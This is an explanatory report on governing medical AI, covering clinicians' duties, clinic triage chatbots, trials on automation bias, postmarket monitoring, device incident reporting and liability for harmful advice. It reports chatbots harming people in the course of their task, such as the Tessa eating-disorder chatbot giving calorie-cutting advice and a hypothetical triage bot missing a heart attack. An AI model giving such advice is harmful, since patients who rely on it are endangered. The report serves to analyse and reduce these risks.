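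Confidentiality depends partly on what the clinician types. Her question has to include the stage of pregnancy and the allergy, but not the patient's name or date of birth. Even without a name, a rare disease, an occupation and a small town may together be enough to identify someone. If she has to include identifying details, she should use a product that her employer has approved and has a contract for. Pulse Today reported that practices in one part of England had been told to get approval from their local health board before using any AI.

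The bodies disagree most about consent. The Federation of State Medical Boards wants doctors to obtain it before applying a tool to a patient's care. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care* asks for it only "in some specific situations". None of the texts clearly explains why looking up a dose in a chatbot should need consent when looking it up in a book doesn't. A sensible rule is to ask for consent before giving the tool the patient's information, and to tell the patient whenever the tool has substantially influenced the decision.

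The federation says that a physician who follows the AI should be prepared to give a rationale, and that one who departs from it should document why and be ready to defend the choice if the patient has a bad outcome. This slightly favours agreement, because a busy doctor can avoid some paperwork by following the AI. She can correct for that by writing the same short note either way, recording the tool and date, what it suggested, what she checked and why she chose the treatment. The texts don't cover whether she should also keep the transcript.

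### When a clinic lets a chatbot answer its patients

These duties assume that a clinician sees the output, but the clinic's chatbot gives patients triage advice that nobody there has read. The WMA's "physician-in-the-loop" principle requires a licensed physician to review all AI outputs before they affect care, so the chatbot would not meet it. In the same statement, the WMA accepts that AI may perform "specific, well-defined tasks" independently under human accountability, but it doesn't specify whether triage is one of them.

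The Federation of State Medical Boards lists chatbots for patient education and triage among common uses of AI. It says a doctor's accountability should increase as a tool's function gets closer to practising medicine, but doesn't say which doctor is accountable when none took part in the conversation. That could be the medical director who approved the chatbot, the patient's usual doctor or whoever was on call.

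The GMC says that developers, employers and doctors who create, test or update a technology remain responsible for that work once it is in use. But it can discipline only individuals on its register, and has no power over the software company or the practice as a business. The General Pharmaceutical Council, by contrast, registers pharmacies as well as pharmacists. It wants pharmacy owners to carry out due diligence on AI tools, according to Pharmacy Business.

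The clinic should name one clinician responsible for the chatbot and give that person the time to oversee it and the power to switch it off. Before the first question, the clinic should tell patients what the chatbot isn't for, how to reach a nurse, and that no clinician will read their answers before they get advice. Patients who prefer the nurse shouldn't have to wait longer. If the clinic can't staff that alternative, patients can't make much use of their right to refuse AI.

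Urgent symptoms can go unnoticed when chatbot transcripts are filed in patients' records. Suppose a patient mentions chest tightness at two in the morning, the chatbot recommends a routine appointment, and the software files the transcript. A doctor would act on that symptom at once, but nobody might open the record for a week. None of these bodies says how soon someone must read it. The clinic should set a time limit and tell patients what it is. It should also have the software alert an on-call clinician to certain symptoms, whatever level of care the chatbot recommended.

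Staff will need their employer's help to meet these duties. HTN reported that Britain's National Commission wants contracts between manufacturers and providers to state who is responsible for each risk control, so that frontline staff aren't "left carrying the full weight" of them. Doctors would still be bound by their professional code, whatever the contract says.

### When a patient arrives with a chatbot's advice

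A patient consulting a chatbot may be the most common of the three situations, given how many people ask chatbots about their symptoms, but the standards cover it least. They are written for clinicians who choose to use AI. The Federation of State Medical Boards says a tool's result "cannot be ignored" once produced, but it is discussing tools that physicians have chosen. A doctor can't tell from the text whether she has to record why she disagreed with a chatbot her patient consulted.

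The ordinary duties to listen, assess and explain still apply. It makes sense for the doctor to take her own history before she reads the chatbot's answer, so that its leading diagnosis doesn't narrow her questions. She should then ask what the patient typed, what the chatbot replied and, most urgently, what the patient has already done about it. In the bromide case, the doctors never saw the conversation. It takes a minute to ask to see it, and another to ask whether the patient has stopped or started any medicine.

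If a doctor mocks the chatbot, the patient may not mention using it next time. The chatbot may also be right, so a patient who asks about a rare condition it suggested deserves an answer based on the symptoms. If the doctor disagrees with the chatbot, she should explain which fact led her to a different conclusion, since the patient may not have told the chatbot about it.

The doctor can also give the patient brief advice about using chatbots in future. The Health Chatbot Users' Guide, as described by Digital Health Insights, has provisional "red lines" that include entering identifying details and calculating medicine doses. Its suggested uses include getting plain-language explanations and refining questions for an appointment. The doctor should briefly record what the patient had read and done, and what she advised. If the chatbot's advice caused harm, a careful doctor would report it,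 even though the GMC's reporting duty may not clearly cover a general-purpose chatbot that isn't legally a medical device.

### What trials of clinicians using AI have found

The largest real-world study took place at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, by clinicians with and without a tool called AI Consult. The tool ran on GPT-4o and checked the clinician's notes during the visit. It showed green for no concern, yellow for something worth a look and red for a possible safety problem. Clinicians had to view red alerts before continuing, but they still made the final decision.

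Independent physicians then reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. Patients' reports of whether they felt better didn't differ significantly between the groups. OpenAI helped run the study. The reviewers judged written records, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes.

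Training and encouragement seem to have mattered. Early in the rollout, clinicians with the tool left about as many red warnings unresolved as those without it. The difference appeared after Penda's managers began coaching staff and tracking how they responded. A clinic that introduces such a tool without similar support may therefore benefit much less.

Trials with written cases also found benefits. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 92 doctors to use their usual resources with or without GPT-4. The GPT-4 group scored 6.5 percentage points higher on treatment decisions but spent about two minutes longer on each case. In a trial in Pakistan, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gain. Doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training scored about 71% on diagnostic reasoning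 with GPT-4o and 43% without it. The difference between the two trials' results is hard to interpret because the tasks, the doctors and their usual resources all differed.

All of these trials used models that are now well behind the best available. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but doctors may therefore check their output less carefully.

### Whether human review works as a safeguard

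In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), the same Pakistani group tested what happens when the advice is wrong. They gave 44 doctors six written cases with ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors saw only correct recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. All the doctors had completed the 20-hour training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and could also use their normal resources.

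Diagnostic accuracy was 85% with the correct advice and 73% with the partly wrong advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the harm was confined to the three cases with faulty advice, accuracy on those fell by about 28 points. A real model won't be wrong half the time. If it were wrong in 5% of cases, the same drop in those cases would lower average accuracy by about 1.4 points, which is less than the gains in the other trials. But that loss would fall entirely on the patients who got wrong advice, whom review is supposed to protect.

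A smaller study, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), is closer to the clinic's situation. In it, 20 primary care doctors answered 18 simulated patient messages with the help of AI drafts. Four drafts contained errors that could harm the patient. Between 13 and 15 of the doctors missed each error, and only one doctor addressed all four. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

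If nurses read all 100,000 of the company's monthly conversations and overlooked 70% of the dangerous recommendations, about the same rate as those doctors, missed emergencies would fall from 100 to 70 a month. The review would take 5,000 hours a month, or about 167 hours of nurses' time for each emergency caught. Fixed red-flag rules would have to perform very badly to catch fewer emergencies per hour of staff time.

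The nurses might do worse than the doctors, because people tend to miss what they are looking for more often when it is rare. More than a fifth of the drafts in the simulation were faulty, whereas the clinic's chatbot under-triages one emergency in every 1,000 conversations. On the other hand, a nurse who only has to check the level of care has an easier job than a doctor proofreading a whole letter. Nobody seems to have measured how well nurses catch a triage chatbot's errors.

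Clinicians may not notice how much they rely on the software. In an interview study, doctors who had used AI in the previous year recognised its risks but felt confident managing them, according to the General Medical Council's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine*. The trials give reason to doubt that confidence.

The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to ask clinicians to decide before they see the AI's opinion. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 doctors work through cases with an AI that gave either the first or the second opinion. The doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that could be due to chance. The score with conventional resources was 75%. The order might matter more when the AI is wrong, but the trial wasn't designed to test that.

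The Penda tool also reversed the usual arrangement by having the clinician do the work while the software checked for mistakes and interrupted only when it detected a possible one. Software doesn't get worse at checking with repetition, so this is a better use of both than asking a person to monitor software that is nearly always right. The clinic could do the same for routine cases. A nurse would choose the level of care from the patient's answers and see the chatbot's choice only if it was more urgent than hers.

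If the clinic relies on nurses to check the chatbot, it should measure how well they do this. The company could mix known bad recommendations into the nurses' queue, without sending them to patients, and count how many the nurses catch. Catching 14 out of 20 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 46% to 88%, so the company should collect about 100 test cases before it enters a figure in the hazard log.

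Review also depends on skills that may fade. The WMA says delegating tasks to AI must not erode the abilities that clinicians need when it fails. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopy. When doctors worked without the AI, they found a precancerous growth in 28% of patients before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised and the AI read images, so it suggests but doesn't show that triage nurses who use chatbots could lose skills too. A clinic could still reasonably have its nurses take some calls without AI each week.

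### Whether the software should meet a professional standard

A nurse who gave triage advice to 1,000 patients a month would need a licence and would have to follow a code of conduct that requires nurses to recognise the limits of their competence, keep patient information confidential and admit mistakes. The chatbot gives the same advice without a licence, and no such code applies to it.

Several bodies are considering how to fill this gap. In May, the Federation of State Medical Boards (2026) announced a workgroup on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no physician supervision. Its work will cover services sold directly to consumers and include identifying "applicable standards of care for AI tools". In 2024 the federation had said that boards regulate only the doctors who use tools. In Britain, HSJ's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review* describes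 National Commission minutes containing a proposal that AI agents show their ability over time before they take on riskier work, as human professionals do.

Supporters of holding chatbots to professional standards can argue that patients rely on medical advice in the same way whoever gives it, so the standard should depend on the task. Product law covers whether a device does what its maker claims. Professional codes also cover conduct, such as putting the patient's interests first, which matters when a company earns more if people keep chatting.

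The American Medical Association (AMA) opposes treating software as a practitioner. Its *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor* distinguishes AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. The consumer group Public Citizen and others object to particular uses. In Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026), 11 organisations asked the federation to push boards to oppose AI prescription renewals until there has been further review of their legality, safety and accountability. The AMA has an obvious interest in keeping medicine for physicians, but its concern is more than self-protection. A licence would give a chatbot a profession's authority, and a company could blame the licensed software when something went wrong.

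The main difficulty with applying a code of conduct to a chatbot is that such codes work by threatening someone's livelihood, and a chatbot has none. Any standard for the software therefore needs a company or a named person to be accountable for meeting it, and once that is in place, licensing the chatbot adds little.

The duties are still useful because a regulator or a large buyer could turn many of them into requirements for the company. "Work within your competence" could become a test of how often the chatbot refers pregnant patients and children to a clinician when it wasn't designed for them. Honesty could mean that it never claims to hold a licence, even when a user presses it. British doctors also have a duty of candour, which requires them to tell patients when their care has gone wrong. Under an equivalent rule, if the company discovered that last month's version had rated 50 emergencies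 as less urgent than they were, it would have to help the practices find those patients and tell them.

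## Monitoring the chatbot after release and acting on incidents

A company can tell patients about emergencies its chatbot missed only if it finds them, and it won't find many by waiting for reports. Suppose a chatbot tells a man with chest tightness to "book a routine appointment", and he has a heart attack two days later. The hospital treats him and may write to his practice, but its letter probably won't mention the chatbot. The company has only the transcript of a short conversation that seemed to end well. Postmarket monitoring, which means collecting and acting on safety information after a product is in use, depends on somebody connecting the letter to the transcript.

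### What to watch

British law requires device makers to monitor their products in use, but participants at a workshop described in MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* (2025) said that makers of AI devices mostly react to incidents. They discussed a dashboard, on trial in two NHS hospitals, that tracks an AI product's outputs over time, how often clinicians agree with it, and whether the incoming data look unusual. The clinic's company could track its chatbot's outputs and incoming data in the same way, but it couldn't measure agreement because no clinician gives an opinion to compare with the chatbot's. Participants thought that products without an expert in the loop, such as chatbots, need monitoring that predicts problems early enough for someone to intervene before harm occurs.

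| What to watch | What it could reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits in the week after milder advice | Missed emergencies | Some patients develop a new problem after the chat |
| Complaints and reports from nurses | Faults that nobody thought to test | A falsely reassured patient has no reason to complain |
| Crisis conversations | Whether the crisis message appears when it should | A keyword search overlooks indirect wording |
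| Share of users sent to each level of care | A sudden shift after an update | A flu outbreak shifts it too |
| Who is asking, and about what | Unintended use, such as parents asking about babies | Many users never state their age |

A dashboard can also hide a decline that affects only one group. The workshop's example had no demographic data, which hospitals often record incompletely. If the chatbot got worse only for the clinic's older patients, the overall figures might barely change.

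The company could message each user the next day to ask what happened. This is cheap and worth doing, but a patient in intensive care won't answer, so the company should record the outcome as unknown when a user doesn't reply.

### How many conversations to review

Suppose the company knows that its chatbot under-triages 5% of emergencies and wants to find out if the rate rises to 10%. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, it needs this many emergencies:

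[(1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)]² ≈ 185

Only 2% of conversations are emergencies, so a random sample needs about 9,250 conversations to include 185 emergencies (185 ÷ 0.02). At three minutes each, reading them takes about 460 hours, or a month's work for three nurses. The original clinic has 1,000 conversations a month, so it would need more than nine months even if it read every one. Checking 20 a day, as Hartford HealthCare planned, would take 15 months. The 100 practices together have 185 emergencies in about three days, so pooling their data makes prompt detection possible if someone can pick out the emergencies.

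The calculation treats the 5% baseline as exact. If the company had to estimate the rate both before and after an update, it would need about 435 emergencies from each period.

The company also has to decide what result should prompt action. Participants in the MHRA workshop suggested a lower threshold for closer monitoring and a higher one for intervention. In a sample of 185 emergencies, the company would expect about nine misses at the usual rate. It could look more closely at 13 or more, which would happen by chance about one time in seven, and intervene at 16 or more, which would happen by chance about 2.4% of the time. If it repeated the test monthly, it would still have roughly a one in four chance of at least one false alarm a year at the higher threshold. That is tolerable if the first response is an investigation. A single death should trigger an investigation regardless of the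 number of misses.

Someone at the workshop suggested a "5% deviation" as a possible threshold, but the phrase is ambiguous. It could mean a rise of five percentage points, from 5% to 10%, or a relative rise of 5%, from 5% to 5.25%. Detecting the smaller rise would take about 60,000 emergencies, or two and a half years of data from all 100 practices.

Targeted sampling reduces the work. Suppose software flags the 10% of conversations that mention symptoms such as chest pain or breathlessness, and these include 80% of the emergencies. Reviewers would then find 185 emergencies in about 1,160 conversations, which takes 58 hours. But the software misses emergencies in which patients described their symptoms indirectly, and the chatbot is likely to miss those too. The table shows a month in which an update doubles the true miss rate without affecting the flagged conversations.

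| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Emergencies | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Missed before the update | 40 (2.5%) | 60 (15%) | 100 (5%) |
| Missed after the update | 40 (2.5%) | 160 (40%) | 200 (10%) |

A company that read only flagged conversations would report a miss rate of 2.5% in both months. It could correct the bias by adding a random sample of unflagged conversations and weighting the results, but only one in 225 of those is an emergency, so finding 50 emergencies would mean reading 11,250 conversations. Starting from hospital letters is probably a better use of the time. Staff at each practice could list patients who needed emergency care within a week of using the chatbot, and a clinician could read their conversations. This method has a different bias, since it misses patients who died at home or used the chatbot anonymously,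 so the company should use it alongside the flags.

### When the model changes

The miss rate can rise even if the company does not change the product. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists supplier updates to the foundation model among the changes that concern the FDA. The company's first defence is to contract for a dated version of the model that the supplier promises not to alter. A fixed version can still perform worse when a new group of patients starts using it.

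The second defence is to repeat the tests. Lenz points out that US quality rules require makers to verify a product again when they change its design, but a generative AI product may drift without a design change. The company should therefore rerun its 300 emergency vignettes on a schedule as well as after each update. Software can score the recommended levels of care, so doctors need to read only the failures and a sample of the rest.

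Comparing the total number of missed emergencies isn't enough to show that an update is safe. The old and new versions might each miss 15 of the 300 emergencies, yet ten of the new version's misses could be cases that the old one got right. If most of those ten involve sepsis, the update has introduced a serious fault even though the total hasn't changed.

When a supplier announces that it will retire a version, the company should switch well before the deadline, so that if the replacement fails in use, it can return to the old version while the supplier still runs it. The company should also avoid responding to every alert with another update, since some workshop participants cited evidence that frequent updates can make drift worse.

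For authorised devices in the United States, a predetermined change control plan lets the maker make agreed changes without a new submission each time. The clinic's company might include new red-flag rules and reworded chatbot questions in its plan, provided that the new version misses no more emergencies than the old one and misses no case of chest pain. It couldn't use the plan to extend the chatbot from adults to children, because that would change the intended use.

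Crowell & Moring advise makers to start the plan during design, because they have to submit it with the original application. A company that relies on the FDA's enforcement discretion has no application, but it could still write a plan and put it in its contracts, so that each practice knows which changes will come without warning. In Britain, the National Commission has recommended a way to authorise changes in advance, according to HTN.

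### Reporting duties for devices

If the chatbot is a device and the regulator enforces the rules, the company must report serious harm to the authorities. The US entries in this table come from the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*.

| Place | Who must report | What | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they recurred | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection or the FDA has asked for such reports |
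| United States | Hospitals and some other facilities | Deaths and serious injuries | 10 working days |
| Great Britain | Manufacturer | Serious incidents | 15 days, and less for the gravest |
| European Union | Manufacturer | Serious incidents | 15 days, 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, 2 for a serious public health threat |

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) does not require physicians' offices to report. The clinic therefore has no federal duty to report the man's heart attack, although its staff are most likely to hear about it. The clinic's contract with the company should require such reports.

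A device "caused or contributed" to an injury if it may have been a factor, including through user error, so the manufacturer can't ignore a case because the patient forgot to mention his arm pain. The 30 days start when any employee learns of the event. A complaint can be any written, electronic or spoken allegation that the device is unsafe or doesn't work properly. A message typed into the chatbot, such as "you said it was indigestion and I ended up in hospital", probably counts, so the manufacturer needs software to find such messages and a person to read them.

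It is less clear whether every missed emergency is a malfunction. US rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet specifications or perform as intended, and the specifications include claims on the label. If the label says the product "tells you whether you need emergency care", each missed emergency is arguably a malfunction, which could mean 100 reports a month. The company might reply that it never promised to catch every case. A similar question arises under British law, which counts erroneous results from diagnostic devices as incidents. Some people at the MHRA workshop feared that such reports would overwhelm the system. The agency responded in its report that this concern doesn't excuse a maker from reporting, and it offered tailored arrangements to makers with many reports.

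Makers in Britain report through an online system for manufacturers, while patients and clinicians use the Yellow Card scheme, best known for side effects of medicines. The scheme has a separate form for software. Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme* quotes guidance that covers near misses and specifically mentions symptom checkers, because a user may decide not to seek advice after reading the output. Organisations that use devices have no legal duty to report, but the MHRA calls it "an essential activity". A Yellow Card provides an early warning and won't always lead to an immediate change, according to MHRA's *What happens after you report?*

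### Reports about chatbots that are not devices

These duties apply only if the product is a medical device, which is still disputed for the most widely used chatbots. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) argues that the FDA should start treating products such as ChatGPT Health as devices. If the FDA agreed, OpenAI would have to investigate and report serious injuries, as other device makers must.

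For now, a patient harmed by a general-purpose chatbot can complain to the company, which handles the complaint under its own policies. The patient can also send a voluntary report to the FDA or a Yellow Card to the MHRA. Such a report might help the regulator notice that people use the product medically, but it doesn't oblige a company outside device law to investigate. The FTC and state attorneys general take consumer complaints, but they look for deception and unfairness and don't usually investigate clinical errors. NHS staff in England can record the event in the national system for patient safety events, which also covers events that don't involve devices.

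The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including serious harm to a person's health, to the European Commission's AI Office. But it is difficult for developers to find out about such harm when the patient never returns to the conversation.

In the United States, the clinic's chatbot might not fit any of these groups. If the FDA has chosen not to enforce device requirements against it, the company probably faces no penalty for failing to report. The company should report serious harm anyway, because other companies' triage chatbots may have the same fault.

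### What the records contain

The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, but according to its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*, they can't establish how often a problem occurs or what caused it. Many events go unreported, nobody verifies that the device was responsible, and the agency doesn't know how often people use each product.

Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 involving products on the FDA's list of AI devices, according to iTiger's *AI Integration in Hospitals Brings Risks of Surgical Errors and Misidentified Organs*. At least 115 of them, about 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The count provides almost no information about patient-facing language models, because the list includes only authorised devices and the FDA had not authorised any such model by then.

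Reports about one surgical device show how hard this evidence is to interpret. In the roughly three years before the TruDi navigation system included AI, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. After AI was added, it received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. The increase is worrying, but surgeons may also have used the device more. The device's owner told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, a study of reports on about 950 AI devices, concluded that the existing system is not enough to judge their safety.

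Britain has even fewer reports on record. HSJ found five Yellow Card reports about AI voice tools in the 12 months to May 2026, although GPs already used these tools widely. It also found that the reporting site recognised only three of 23 registered suppliers, a fault the MHRA then corrected. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Call for Evidence Summary of Findings* reports that some respondents didn't know the scheme covers devices. Some makers may also hesitate to report incidents for fear of seeming to admit fault. A clinic therefore shouldn't assume that a tool is safe because no incidents have been reported.

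Public access to incident reports is set to improve in both countries. FDA (2026) announced a single public database with near-immediate publication and planned to add devices by the end of May, but in late July its *MDR Data Files* page still listed that move as pending. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that companies' reporting duties are unchanged. In Britain, the Commission wants the public to be able to search for incidents involving a particular AI device, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), though this will help only if people report the incidents.

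### Responding to an incident

In 2023, the people responsible for Tessa, a chatbot offered by the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), learned of a fault when users publicised conversations in which it gave advice on losing weight and cutting calories. Such advice is dangerous for many people with eating disorders. NEDA quickly took the chatbot down, which contained the problem. Researchers had designed Tessa to give prewritten replies, but Cass, the company that ran it, had since added generative AI. NEDA said nobody had told it about the change, while Cass said the contract allowed it.

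The clinic's company can prepare by agreeing a procedure with its practices before launch. For the man with chest tightness, it would go as follows:

1. Contain the fault. The company makes the chatbot show a fixed emergency message to anyone who mentions chest symptoms. Switching everything off might do more harm at night, when some patients would have no other source of advice, but it is the right choice if nobody can tell how far the fault extends.
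2. Preserve the evidence. Someone saves the transcript, the time, the model version, the standing instructions, any documents the chatbot retrieved and what the patient saw on the screen. This has to happen before anyone edits the product or a routine deletion removes the log.
3. Assess the harm. A clinician who didn't build the chatbot contacts the patient and reviews his care. The company searches for other patients who received similar advice, and replays the man's messages at least 59 times to catch a fault that appears only in some runs.
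4. Notify people. The practices need to know at once so that they can call back patients who may still be at risk. The company also tells the model's supplier and, where the law requires it, the regulator, without waiting to establish the cause.
5. Correct the fault. This might mean a new red-flag rule, different questions or an earlier model version. For a regulated device, the correction may itself need a report. In the United States, a maker generally has 10 working days to report a correction made to reduce a risk to health.
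6. Retest the whole product. The company runs all 300 emergencies again and adds new cases based on the man's conversation, with different wording and missing details. A chatbot that now passes only his exact messages hasn't improved much.
7. Update the safety case. The company reopens the entry for missed emergencies in the hazard log, revises the estimated rate if the evidence supports it, and decides with the practices whether the original safety claim still holds. If it doesn't, the fixed message stays in place.

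The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees Britain's health professional regulators, wants incident reports to separate faults in the product from problems in how people use it. That distinction helps in choosing a correction, but it can be hard to draw for a chatbot. For example, if a user never mentioned the pain in his arm, the company should check whether the chatbot asked about it.

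## Working out who is liable when advice causes harm

Whether the chatbot asked about arm pain could also decide a lawsuit. Suppose the man with chest tightness survives his heart attack but can no longer work. The company's investigation may explain what went wrong, but he will probably have to sue to get compensation. A clinician, the clinic, the software company and the foundation model's developer may blame one another. Liability rules differ between countries and between US states, and courts have decided very little about chatbots.

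### What the patient has to prove

In a negligence claim, the man has to prove that the defendant owed him a duty of care, breached it by falling below the standard of care, and thereby caused him damage. The standard is the skill and care that the law expects of a reasonable professional in the circumstances. In a product liability claim, he has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused his damage, but he doesn't usually have to prove that anyone was careless.

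One wrong answer doesn't prove a defect. The company can argue that its chatbot handles 95% of emergencies correctly and that nurses miss some too. Many US courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm at an acceptable cost, so the man might point to the fixed red-flag rules considered earlier. Each month, those rules would catch 50 emergencies that the chatbot misses and send nearly 1,200 people to hospital needlessly. If each needless visit cost $1,500 and one in ten missed emergencies led to serious harm, the rules would cost about $350,000 for each serious injury prevented. A jury could easily find that cost reasonable, since a permanent heart injury can cost far more.

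Both sides could probably use the company's hazard log as evidence. It shows that the company took the risk seriously, but also that it knew about missed emergencies and had considered a control. A company shouldn't respond by keeping a vaguer log, because no analysis would look worse.

### Why causation is hard to prove after a conversation

The transcript shows what the chatbot wrote but not what the man would have done with better advice. A defendant could argue that the man would have stayed at home anyway, as many patients seem to have done after similar advice from the US COVID-19 tool described earlier.

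He also has to show that earlier treatment would have helped. Suppose 80% of patients like him avoid lasting damage if they reach hospital promptly, compared with 40% if they arrive two days late. Of 100 late arrivals, 60 have lasting damage, and 40 of those would have avoided it by arriving promptly. The delay therefore probably caused his injury (40 ÷ 60 ≈ 67%). If only 55% avoided damage with prompt treatment, the figure would be 15 out of 60, or 25%, and he would lose under the traditional rule, which requires more than 50%. English courts apply that rule to medical injuries, while many US states allow a malpractice claim for the lost chance itself.

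Courts usually decide each step in causation separately. If a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the patient would have gone to hospital and a 67% chance that going would have helped, the claim can succeed, even though the chance that both are true is about 40%.

The model may have changed or become unavailable by the time of the trial. An expert who replays the man's messages on a newer version learns little about the old one, and even the same version may answer differently. If the man never mentioned his arm pain, the defendants will say that he contributed to the injury. That could reduce his damages, but the argument is weaker if the chatbot never asked about it.

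### Claims against the four possible defendants

| Defendant | Possible claim | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Approved the chatbot carelessly, or ignored an alarming transcript | Never treated him or saw the conversation |
| Clinic | Chose or supervised the chatbot badly, and gave misleading advice through its website | Relied reasonably on the company's safety case |
| Software company | Defective design, poor warnings or careless testing | The advice suited what he typed, or the clinic ignored the conditions of use |
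| Foundation model developer | Supplied a defective component | Supplied a general-purpose model and didn't design the triage product |

The claim against an individual clinician is usually the weakest, because nobody at the practice read the conversation before the patient acted on the chatbot's advice. It becomes much stronger if a nurse saw "chest tightness" in an alert and did nothing. A breach of a professional code can support such a claim but doesn't prove it.

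The clinic is in a worse position, at least in Britain. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services* (2018), a receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait up to five hours, although a triage nurse would have seen him within 30 minutes. He went home, got worse and was left permanently disabled. The UK Supreme Court held the hospital trust liable for the misleading information. A clinic that lets a chatbot tell patients how long they can wait could face a similar claim, and blaming the software is unlikely to be a successful defence. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

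In the United States, ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* (2026) warns that institutions that authorise AI tools take on a duty to supervise them. The law firm advises health organisations to check that their insurance covers AI-related claims and to negotiate indemnities from vendors for under-triage. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, so its value depends on the vendor's money and insurance. Suppose a jury awards a patient $4 million and puts 80% of the blame on the vendor and 20% on the clinic, but the vendor can pay only $1 million. Where the law makes each defendant liable for the whole award, the clinic pays the other $3 million. Where each owes only its own share, the clinic pays $800,000 and the patient is left $2.2 million short.

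The software company is the most obvious defendant because it designed the chatbot and wrote the safety case. The foundation model's developer is harder to sue. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide sued the company behind Character.AI and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her claim against Google as a component supplier go ahead because she had alleged that Google contributed technology and helped build its models into the app. The clinic's software company only rents a standard model, so the man would probably need to show a fault in the model itself.

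### Whether a chatbot owes a duty like a doctor's

A chatbot isn't a legal person and can't owe a duty, so the question is what duty its maker owes. In *Garcia*, the judge found it enough at an early stage of the case to allege that the companies had released a product that created a foreseeable risk they could control. That duty is closer to a manufacturer's ordinary duty than to a doctor's duty to a patient.

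In a different kind of case, a woman sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University. The company argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence would be much weaker for the clinic's chatbot, because a company that promises to tell people whether they need emergency care would struggle to argue that a missed emergency was unforeseeable.

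Some claimants use licensing laws to try to hold chatbot companies to a standard closer to a doctor's. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, breaking a safety law can count as a breach of duty if the law was meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm they suffered. If courts accept that a chatbot practised medicine unlawfully, claimants may not need to argue about what a reasonable software company would have done. No court seems to have accepted this theory for a chatbot yet.

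### Whether software output is a product

American courts have traditionally refused to treat ideas and words as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two mushroom hunters who needed liver transplants after they relied on an encyclopedia and ate poisonous mushrooms. The court held that the book's contents weren't a product. It contrasted them with aeronautical charts, which can count as products because they are technical tools, and suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might be a product too. A triage chatbot consists of words, like an encyclopedia, but people use it to decide where to go for care, much as they use a chart to navigate.

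The *Garcia* judge treated Character.AI as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app's design, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions in it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats the ruling as a sign that courts are extending to AI systems the design-focused reasoning they have used for social media.

The man should therefore complain that the chatbot lacked red-flag rules and didn't ask about arm pain, not just that one sentence was wrong. National Law Review noted that OpenAI's own filings call ChatGPT a "software based service". A court that accepted this description could dismiss product liability claims against OpenAI. He could still sue for negligence, but he would have to prove carelessness.

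### Whether Section 230 protects generated text

Online companies have long relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act when people sue over harmful content. Under the text quoted by Reason, courts can't treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Facebook is therefore not usually liable for a user's post recommending bromide. In the case of the man with chest tightness, however, the chatbot itself generated the advice to "book a routine appointment". Legal experts cited by Fortune (2025) thought it unclear whether the law covers AI-generated content, and in some cases unlikely.

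An article in Daily Journal rejects one defense a company could raise, that its model only "remixes" other people's words from its training data. It cites the law professor Eugene Volokh, who points out that people also build their sentences from words they have met before and are still responsible for them. The company would have a better argument if the chatbot quoted a web page word for word, but advice about one patient's symptoms has no such source text.

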